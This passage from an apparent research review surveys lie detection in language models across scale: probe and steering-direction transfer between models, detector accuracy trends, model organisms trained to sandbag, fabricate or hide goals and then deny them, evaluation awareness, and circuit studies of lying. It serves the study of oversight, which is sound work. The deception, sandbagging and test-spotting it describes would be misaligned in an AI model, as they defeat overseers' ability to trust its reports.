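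Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map between models without running any text through them. They fitted it using 100,000 tokens and the vector each model uses for each token when turning its final activation into word probabilities. Directions mapped from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters usually changed the 8-billion-parameter model's answers in much the same way as its own directions did. The behaviours included sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to being shut down. Because the map matches output words, the directions may work by making the same words more likely in both models, which would be a shared but fairly shallow effect.

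*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers the largest jump in model size and studies reasoning models that keep checking their own work. Vitenko trained two networks on Qwen3-1.7B, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild an activation from a description. At 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express doubt, he edited the description to predict another solution step instead. He took the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions as a steering direction, then used ridge regression to map it into three larger Qwen3 models. The table shows how much steering shortened their answers to 400 maths questions.

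| Model | Text saved by the translated direction | Text saved by a translated random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | −6.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.2% | −7.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.1% | −3.5% (on development questions) |

In the small model itself, the direction shortened answers by 30.2%. The random directions made answers longer, so the maps alone can't explain the reductions. This is strong evidence that a direction from a small model can control a behaviour in a far larger one. However, the percentages are similar partly because Vitenko chose each model's steering strength to match the small model's reduction as closely as possible, among strengths that reduced accuracy only slightly. All four models also come from one family and share a tokenizer.

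The verbal descriptions transferred much less well. Describing the 1.7B model's own activations in words and rebuilding them from the descriptions preserved 63% of the variance. Sending the 8B and 30B models' activations through the maps and the 1.7B model's describer preserved 33% and 39%, respectively. The maps alone preserved 58% and 69%, so most of the loss came from the verbal descriptions.

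Vitenko also looked at places where the 1.7B model and a larger one were given the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting. The descriptions mostly covered the shared text and barely reflected this difference, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.19. A tool that described a small model's lies could fail in the same way on a larger model, by reporting that a conversation involves deception without showing what the larger model is about to do.

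### The direct test on lies

In *Rift*, Nyoma used relative representations to transfer lie probes between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and SmolLM2-1.7B. The lies and honest answers concerned 24 facts from geography, science and history. Nyoma took activations from about two-thirds of the way through each model and compared them with the activations for 48 neutral anchor prompts. Nyoma then put the resulting lists of comparisons on a common scale within each model and trained a logistic-regression probe on one model's lists.

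Most of the lies came from a role-play prompt that told the model to treat a true answer as wrong. A second set came from a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false.

| What differs between training and test | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model family | 0.933 |
| Lying prompt | 0.873 |
| Model family and lying prompt | 0.821 |

All six transfers between families with the same prompt scored at least 0.87, far above the scores from shuffled labels. This could reflect a lie signal that different families share. But changing the prompt within one model lowered scores more than changing the model did, so the probes depended at least partly on how the prompt asked for the lie. Changing the prompt doesn't remove every confound either. Both lying prompts ask for a false answer, so a probe could be detecting that request, as in the single-model experiments.

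The lying prompts were also longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to the same length, probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, scoring 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer in the pairs that included Phi-3 collapsed or reversed, and the score from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

A score near 0 means the ranking was reversed, so the information was still there. The filler moved Phi-3's lists much further than those of the other two models, and Nyoma could not tell whether the original result had depended on length or the filler had caused a new problem. The flipped rankings that Alpman and Altun saw with relative representations suggest that the translation method could be the cause. Repeating the test with a Procrustes map would help settle this.

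Steering gave a clear negative result, but only within one model. Nyoma added Qwen's lie direction while the model answered eight questions it normally got right. The replies became incoherent, such as "Harmony" in place of "Mercury", and none of the eight was a plausible lie. Checking only whether the right answer disappeared would have counted all eight as successes. Subtracting the direction while the model was lying never restored the truth. Nyoma concludes that deception in these models can be detected but not controlled by steering.

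That conclusion may be too broad. Luikham's directions greatly increased fabrication in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so Nyoma's failure could come from using a small model or from how he built the direction. Nyoma also didn't steer one model with another's lie direction, so the shared-effect test still hasn't been done for deception.

*Rift* also includes a measure that needs no translation. Nyoma stacks the activations from one answer into a matrix and computes its singular values *σᵢ*, which show how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. Residual rank is the share left over after the largest eight:

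RR = 1 − (*σ*₁ + … + *σ*₈) / Σ *σᵢ*

A higher residual rank means the activations are harder to summarise with a few directions. Instructed lies had a higher residual rank than honest answers on every fact tested. The average ratio was 1.41 in both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 2.58 in Phi-3-mini. Nyoma interprets the extra complexity as a conflict between the lie and the model's knowledge. In two small GPT-2 models trained to lie when given a trigger, residual rank was more than twice as high as in copies that had learned only the wrong answers.

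The equal ratios in the two Qwen models are the closest *Rift* comes to a comparison across sizes. They are weak evidence for persistence, because many processes could make activations more complex. Length also affects the measure. After padding, the ratio in the 1.5B model fell from 1.49 to 1.33 on 20 geography facts, although the lie still scored higher on all 20.

### Interpreting success and failure

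If a translated probe catches lies, both models represent something that correlates with lying, and the map matches it between them. As with a probe used on a single model, this correlate could be the instruction to lie or the wording of the reply. The risk of mistaking such a correlate for deception is greatest when both models read the same finished lie, because the map was fitted to match activations on shared text and should carry over any property of the text well. Lies that the large model writes itself, without being instructed to lie, would be a much stricter test.

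A failed transfer is even harder to interpret. The map may have shrunk the lie direction, the probe may have relied on quirks of the small model, or the two models may lie on different questions. Sadeghi and Becker decline to call any pair of models unshared because of the first possibility. The kind of lie also matters, even when a probe is tested on the model it was trained on. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), lie probes for three models with 24 to 72 billion parameters had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie in their training data, but only 0.67 on other kinds.

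Suppose a probe trained on a small model's instructed lies scores 0.67 on a large model's spontaneous lies. If a probe trained on the large model's own instructed lies also scores 0.67 on them, the whole loss comes from the change in the kind of lie. If that second probe scores 0.95, the loss comes from the map used to carry the first probe between the models, or from a real difference between them. Carrying a truthfulness probe through the same map would help separate these two explanations, although the map could still have shrunk the lie direction in particular.

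## Do lie detectors become more or less accurate as models grow?

Researchers can train a new detector for each model, instead of translating a probe, and plot its accuracy against the model's size or capability. Accuracy usually rises for lies that a prompt asks for. Nobody appears to have measured the trend for lies that models learned in training, and two studies of such lies in models with 27 billion parameters disagree about how well detectors catch them. Rising accuracy is weak evidence for the persistence hypothesis, because a detector can become more accurate while the mechanism behind the lies changes.

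### The baseline probe

The usual baseline is a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained it on activations from a single layer, using instruction pairs like those described earlier. A reply's score is the average of the probe's scores on its tokens. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary replies.

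Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at this threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method scores whole replies, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary replies. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies on a role-playing test, down from 96%.

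Pooling tokens can lower a threshold because short replies contribute few tokens. Suppose 98 of 100 ordinary replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0.2 or less, and the other two have five tokens each, all scoring 0.9. Flagging scores above 0.2 would flag only 10 of the 9,810 tokens, about 0.1%, but two of the 100 replies, twice as many as intended. It is uncertain whether short replies caused the error in this case.

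The correction leaves the probe's AUROC unchanged but affects its balanced accuracy, which Cooney and colleagues use for their scaling curves. Part of any rise or fall in those curves could therefore come from differences in how well the threshold suits each model.

### Prompted lies across 31 models

Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters on trivia questions. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked each question again under a prompt that encouraged honesty and under one that encouraged lying, for example through pressure, role-play or a direct order. They compared four detectors, retraining the first three for every model:

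- The Goldowsky-Dill probe.
- A Did-You-Lie probe, which uses the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie in the last message?"
- An unrelated-questions classifier, which asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and uses the probabilities of the two answers.
- A judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which sees the model's reply and written reasoning but not the system prompt.

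All four detectors became more accurate as models became more capable. The rank correlation between accuracy and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability, ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. But the index is a poor guide to model size. Qwen3.5-4B scores 27, while the much larger but older Llama-3.3-70B scores 14. Within a model family, where size is one of the main differences, the trend is less regular. The table shows balanced accuracy.

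| Model | Goldowsky-Dill probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
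| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

In Gemma 4, the Goldowsky-Dill probe improved steadily with model size, while the Did-You-Lie probe did worst on the largest model. A researcher who tried only the Did-You-Lie probe on this family might have concluded that larger models' lies are harder to detect. Small changes to the method can also matter as much as the choice of model. When Cooney and colleagues reworded the Did-You-Lie question to ask whether the model had been honest, balanced accuracy on DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.87 to 0.73.

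A simpler explanation for the judge's trend is that the more capable models in the study are newer and nearly all write out their reasoning, which gives the judge more evidence. The judge scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on the four models that write no separate reasoning, and at least 0.74 on all the others.

### Lies that models learned in training

Researchers can label a prompted lie fairly easily because they can check that the model knows the answer. Establishing that a fine-tuned model is lying is harder, because a model trained to deny a fact may have come to believe the denial or may produce it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied.

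Asking the model about its hidden behaviours is not a reliable check either. Llama-3.3-70B, the base of many such organisms, reported hidden behaviours it had never learned on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 organisms of seven types on those two Qwen models. One type assumes the user is a woman, another invents citations when it answers questions about AI safety, and a third deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. They trained each organism to discuss its behaviour openly in its written reasoning but deny it in its reply.

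They checked for belief in two ways. First, they discarded any reply whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Second, they tested the gender and maths organisms on new tasks where the belief was relevant, without asking about it. One task was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The gender organisms used the gender from their training in 60% of cases on Qwen3.5-27B and 78% on Qwen3.6-27B. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

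The first check gives the judge an unfair advantage, because a lie enters the test only if the written reasoning reveals it, and the judge reads that reasoning. Other ways of verifying belief have a similar problem. Showing what a model really believes is itself a form of lie detection, so the test leaves out any lie that no available method can expose.

The judge reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these organisms. The other three detectors had much lower medians on them than on prompted lies by the same base models.

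| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Fine-tuning is only part of the explanation. Cooney and colleagues also prompted the ordinary Qwen3.5-27B to behave like the gender organisms. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still performed at about chance, so they fail on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The prompted and fine-tuned models both falsely deny knowledge, and a similar probe ranked answers backwards on this kind of lie in Liars' Bench. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning did cause its drop.

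Since all 13 organisms have 27 billion parameters, these results don't show whether trained-in lies become easier or harder to detect with scale.

### Better results on the same organisms

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reported much better detection on seven of the same organisms. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for belief:

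1. The conversation itself establishes the fact, for example in the result of a tool call.
2. The model states the fact when researchers remove the pressure to deny it.
3. The model must have learned the fact to do well in training.

The training transcripts rely on facts from the conversation or common knowledge, so the same labels work for any competent model. The hidden-goal organisms test whether the resulting probes also detect lies about beliefs that do not appear in the text.

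For each organism, the researchers compared false denials of its own hidden goal with truthful denials of goals it did not have. They removed the written reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" Their axial probe is a small transformer that takes activations from six layers and every token of the last exchange. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the maths organism.

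The eighth organism, which the researchers trained themselves, provides the best evidence that the probe detects more than wording. It steers customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt lists the customer as enterprise tier. Denying this goal is therefore a lie with enterprise customers but honest with free ones, although the two prompts differ by only one line. The probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free ones. Its AUROC for the free denials was still 0.745, so the topic of the question probably accounts for some of the separation.

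The two studies' results differ less than their main figures suggest, because one study emphasises balanced accuracy and the other AUROC. At a threshold that flags at most 2% of honest answers, the axial probe caught a median of 37% of lies across the seven shared organisms, which is a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, close to the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set this threshold using each organism's own honest answers, whereas Cooney and colleagues set theirs using ordinary requests.

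A difference remains when both studies use AUROC and similar honest answers for comparison. The median is then 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Much of this gap seems to come from the probe's design. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used linear probes on single layers, the median fell to between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The rest could come from several other differences:

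- **Training data:** the Did-You-Lie probe learned only from questions about which country a city is in.
- **Base models:** Cooney and colleagues averaged over Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 organisms, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only Qwen3.6.
- **Written reasoning:** Hollinsworth and colleagues left the reasoning in the text for this comparison. They had selected lies whose reasoning reveals the goal, so their probe may share some of the judge's advantage.

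The maths organism also raises doubts about the labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it doesn't believe it has a hidden goal when the conversation contains no maths. They added an earlier exchange in which it answered a maths question, and kept as lies only the cases where it had underperformed. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They suggest that the added exchange activates the belief. But the conversation now contains the deliberately wrong answer, so the probe could instead be detecting that the denial contradicts the text.

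Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a simple baseline that doesn't use activations. They asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The median AUROC was 0.91, the same as for the axial probe, which limits what these scores show about probes. Both methods may depend on the model's ability to judge its own responses, which could improve with scale.

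### What else improves with scale

Besides the organisms, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested nine models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi families, with a new set of probes for each. In one test, an AI agent secretly worked on a harmful side task while doing its assigned job. In each family with several sizes, every probe had a far lower AUROC on the smallest model.

But the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, was also bad at both tasks. It completed the hidden task in about 6% of attempts, compared with 75% for the largest Qwen model, and never completed the assigned one. An agent that can't carry out its own plan may give a probe little to detect. Changing the question that the researchers added before taking the activations also moved the AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. The smallest model may have struggled with some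 of the questions.

In another test, the researchers gave models a hint that changed their answer to an exam question, then asked whether they would have given the same answer without it. Detection was again weakest on the two models that use the fewest parameters per token. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe and the model's own yes-or-no probabilities both scored nearly perfectly.

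The amount of data used to train a probe can also change how accuracy appears to vary with model size. One type of nonlinear probe gained 0.175 in AUROC on Kimi K3 when its training set grew from 39,000 to about 153,000 transcripts, but only 0.006 on the largest Qwen model.

Mislabelled lies are a particular problem in small models, which more often fail to deceive when told to. In Boxo and colleagues' study, the judge counted 66.5% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's attempted deceptions as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. If researchers labelled every attempt as a lie, a detector that flagged only the responses the judge counted as deceptive, and passed every honest answer, would have a balanced accuracy of 0.83 on the smaller model and 0.90 on the larger one. Its accuracy would rise without any change in the detector or in how the models lie.

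Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions, which should reduce this effect. Their probes' accuracy still rose from chance at 1.5 billion parameters to 70–80% above 7 billion. Part of the rise may come from larger models knowing more. An argument for a wrong answer to an exam question is a lie only if the model knows the answer is wrong, and a small model is less likely to know. Cooney and colleagues address this by testing each model only on questions it answers correctly, but a small model may still be less certain of those answers.

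Knowledge matters less when the prompt supplies the facts, as in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. That study used lie detectors to help label the answers for training Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. With thresholds set so that each detector caught 99% of lies, undetected deception after training fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. This drop does not directly measure detector accuracy, because the thresholds fixed the share of lies caught and the result also depends on how each model responded to the training.

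Even with perfect labels, separately trained probes may detect different signals, because a model's activations can contain many directions that a probe can use. Boxo and colleagues trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 usable directions in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter one. The increase could come from larger models developing new ways to represent deception, or from their longer activation vectors, which give a probe more room to separate the same two sets of answers.

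### Similar scores from different cues

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use, shows how a scaling curve can mislead. According to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), this ability follows a power law in model size, which would let researchers forecast the awareness of future models. The study tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, it built a probe at every layer from the average difference between activations on test and deployment prompts. It then plotted how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5.

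This measure has two weaknesses. It treats an AUROC of 0.2, which ranks prompts backwards, as the same amount of awareness as an AUROC of 0.8. It also picks the best layer using the same data used to compute the score, and larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances to score high by luck. The study covered only one or two sizes for some families. It also left the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, out of the main analysis, citing unusual results and possible exposure to benchmark data.

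*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the test with more sizes per family and found no such law. The table shows each model's best AUROC, where in the network it occurred, and the model's accuracy when asked directly whether a prompt was a test.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer (1 = last) | Accuracy when asked |
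|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |

As model size increased, AUROC rose and fell in Qwen2.5 and declined in Gemma 2. Two checks for memorised test questions showed no sign that contamination explained the results. The strongest signal moved from late layers in most of the smaller models to early layers in the largest. The 3B and 14B Qwen models have similar scores, but their best probes are at opposite ends of the network.

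Manek suggests that larger models may represent the difference more abstractly, which would make it available earlier. But the result for the 14B model points to a simpler explanation. That model has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.02 is the input to the first layer. The model has not yet combined information from different tokens at that point, so a probe there can detect only which tokens a prompt contains.

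Other probes for evaluation awareness detect the layout of the prompt. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from real chat requests. When she rewrote the chat requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training the probe on test questions and real requests in both formats reduced this to 7.2%. However, the informal test questions and the real requests came from different datasets, so this probe may have learned to recognise the datasets.

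The cues models use to recognize tests may also change with size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to decide whether a prompt was a test and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons. In the models with 12 billion and 14 billion parameters, that share was about 60%, and remembered benchmarks or reasoning about the prompt's purpose made up about 35%.

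A second measurement supported the same conclusion without relying on the model's stated reasons, which may not match its internal computation. Singh and Chaudhary estimated how much each token contributed to the decision. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium.

A lie detector could become more accurate as models grow but detect something different in each model. For example, a small model's probe might detect the wording of an instruction to lie, while a large model's probe detects that the model internally represents its statement as false. Two models could also lie by the same mechanism, but one model's probe could score much lower because of bad labels or a badly placed threshold.

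## Do matching features do the same work in both models?

Crosscoders and probes can show that two models represent something similar when they lie. But a mechanism is a causal process, so the models share one only if the matching feature also has the same causes and effects in both. Researchers have compared mechanisms this way across model sizes for a few simple tasks. Causal studies of lying also exist, including one of models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but nobody appears to have traced a lie step by step in both a small and a large model.

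### Patching, ablation and attribution

Most of these studies examine attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Researchers have three main ways to measure how much such a component matters:

- Activation patching runs the model on two inputs that lead to different answers, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how far the answer moves.
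- Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or with its average. Removing almost anything can damage a model, so researchers compare the result with the effect of removing random components.
- Attribution estimates the effect of patching every component at once. It multiplies the change in each component's activation by the gradient, which shows how sensitive the answer is to that activation.

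Patching and ablation can give different results when a model has spare components. Suppose two heads each add 1 to a signal, and the model lies whenever the total reaches 1. Copying either head's activation from a lying run into an honest run produces the lie. Removing either head from the lying run doesn't stop the lie, because the other still adds 1. If large models have more spare heads, ablation could miss a mechanism in a large model that it would find in a small one.

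A circuit is a set of components that can reproduce a behaviour without help from the rest of the model. To test one, researchers corrupt everything outside it and compute its faithfulness:

*F* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* measures performance on the task, and "nothing" means every component is corrupted. If the whole model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.2, and the fully corrupted model scores 0, then faithfulness is 0.8.

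### The same algorithm in different heads

The main study of circuits across scale is from 2024. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". By the end of training, Pythia-160M does this in three steps:

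1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to direct later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely.

Individual heads did not keep these roles. One head in Pythia-160M started copying names after 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, and other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues therefore compared algorithms instead of components. For each step of the algorithm, they measured the effect of disabling the heads with that role, as a share of the effect of disabling everything that could influence the next step. This share generally stayed above 50% throughout training and in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

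This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist as models get larger. But all the models except the weakest ended up about equally good at the tasks tested, whereas small and large models differ greatly in how well they lie. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks allow a greater variety of algorithms.

Whether two algorithms count as the same also depends on how detailed the description is. Under the formal definition in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), every model has a trivial circuit that computes the whole answer in one step. A description such as "recall the truth, then say something else" is nearly as coarse, and would fit most lies by most models.

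### Later comparisons are less tidy

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) repeated the John and Mary task on three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Xu removed one type of head at a time and measured how many percentage points the accuracy changed.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads, which attend to the token before | −82 | +6 | +26 |
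| Name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model depends most on a different type of head. Pythia improved slightly without its name-mover heads, which Tigges and colleagues had found important throughout the Pythia family. The results may conflict because Xu chose heads by where they attend, while the earlier study also required that removing them hurt performance. The three models differ in training data or architecture but hardly in size, so matching heads could still do the same work across sizes within a family. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) supports this for simple copying, reporting a common core of heads in Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

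Overlap between two circuits means little without a control task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. With one attribution method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. That method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components, while the circuits that two different methods found for the same task shared only 23%. If the lying circuits of a small and a large model overlapped by half, the shared components could therefore be ones that the models use for everything.

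A model may also have more than one circuit for the same answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for separate groups of neurons that could each flip an answer. It found them for one of seven questions in Qwen3-1.7B, four in Llama-3.2-1B and five in Gemma-3-1B. Two researchers could therefore correctly identify different circuits for the same answer in one model.

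In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a large model's circuit from a small one's by learning a matrix that converts importance scores for the small model's components into scores for the large model's. The table gives faithfulness on a multiple-choice task, averaged over circuits of different sizes. An untrained matrix scores about 0.25 on this task.

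| Small → large model | Predicted circuit | Circuit found directly in the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 |

The two Llama predictions are about equally faithful, and the comparison looks worse at 8B because the direct circuit is much better there. This weakens Shao and colleagues' conclusion that transfer gets harder as the gap in size grows. Scrambling the small model's scores reduced the 3B result to 0.27, so the small model's circuit does contain useful information about the larger model's circuit.

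### Which components matter for lying?

The most detailed account concerns short lies told on instruction. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about facts such as the capital of Australia. Wrong answers like "Sydney" began to form at the chat-template tokens just before the reply. By blocking attention in different layers, the researchers traced a rough sequence:

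1. Around layer 10, the template tokens collect information about the subject of the question.
2. Around layers 11 and 12, they collect the instruction to lie.
3. Around layer 13, the last token before the reply reads the result.

Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced its rate of lying to the rate at which it makes ordinary mistakes. The researchers report consistent findings in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is about the same size. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder skips the template tokens where these lies form.

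Some of these steps may not be specific to lying. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) tracked the direction that separates true from false statements through the layers of the same Llama model. The direction was similar under honest and lying prompts in the early layers, but from the middle layers on the two versions diverged until they were nearly opposite. Patching a handful of middle-layer attention heads from lying runs into honest ones reproduced most of the change in the answer and also made the directions diverge.

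However, the direction for left and right turned in a similar way when the model described a scene from another person's viewpoint. A small and a large model could share this process because both can adapt an answer to instructions, even if they deceive differently.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, repeated a causal study across 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, Pandey ranked attention heads by how differently they respond to true and false statements, then ranked them again by how differently they respond to a user's correct and incorrect beliefs. The top heads in the two rankings overlapped by 40% to 87%. Unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment, produced less overlap, so general-purpose heads explain only part of the overlap.

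Pandey calls the first task "factual lying", but the model only has to judge whether a statement is true. In seven models that also lied when instructed to, 25% to 74% of the top attention heads for lying were also top heads for sycophancy, with no clear trend by size. This recurring overlap is mild evidence that the shared mechanism persists across models, but Pandey compared two tasks within each model and did not match heads between models.

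The shared heads also had opposite effects on sycophancy in the two models, although they met the same selection criteria. Zeroing them in Gemma-2-2B raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on facts barely changed. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing them lowered the rate by 61 percentage points.

In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the 57 shared heads with their average output had no clear effect on sycophancy. Patching them still restored 13% of the difference between the two runs, compared with under 1% for random heads. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, as in the example with two heads. That is plausible, but redundancy alone would not predict the result in Llama-3.3-70B, where removing the shared heads moved the score by 20% in the unexpected direction, compared with 3% for random heads.

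### Detection without control

A feature that is easy to read in both models may not be the one that controls their behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Steering with the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model refuse less often, so it made up more answers.

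The researchers also built two directions from the vectors the model uses to output particular words. The detection direction favours cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", and the refusal direction favours words such as "cannot". Their cosine similarity was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, and it was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters. Galeone and colleagues regard this small positive value as a stable sign of the gap between detection and control.

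The word lists could produce much of that value by themselves. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" is on opposite sides. The detection direction averages five words on each side and the refusal direction four, so each shared word contributes 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20. If all the word vectors were orthogonal and equally long, the cosine would be

(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√0.4 × √0.5) ≈ 0.11

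The similar cosines are therefore weak evidence that the four models share a mechanism. Galeone and colleagues also found that the cosine does not predict whether steering will work. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) adds that two directions can point different ways even if one process uses information from the other, so researchers have to test the heads involved.

The models' behaviour is more informative. Llama-3.2-1B had a similar angle between the two directions but refused every question about an invented thing, while Gemma usually made up an answer. Llama must refuse through some mechanism that these directions don't capture. Two models can evidently share a readable signal but use it in opposite ways, so a lie probe that transfers well could also be reading a signal that the models use differently. A gap between what a probe can read and what drives behaviour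 might also explain why steering failed in *Rift* although the probes worked. Successful steering, such as Luikham's, still doesn't show which components normally produce the direction.

### Why there is no circuit for strategic deception

The closest work on unprompted deception is *The Point of No Return* by Merrill and Srivastava (2026). They gave four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters an incentive to deceive in five settings, including a card game, used-car sales and financial advice. After selected sentences of the model's reasoning, they sampled 50 continuations and measured the share that ended in deception. A jump of more than 30 percentage points in that share after one sentence marked a point of commitment. On average, the first such point came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning.

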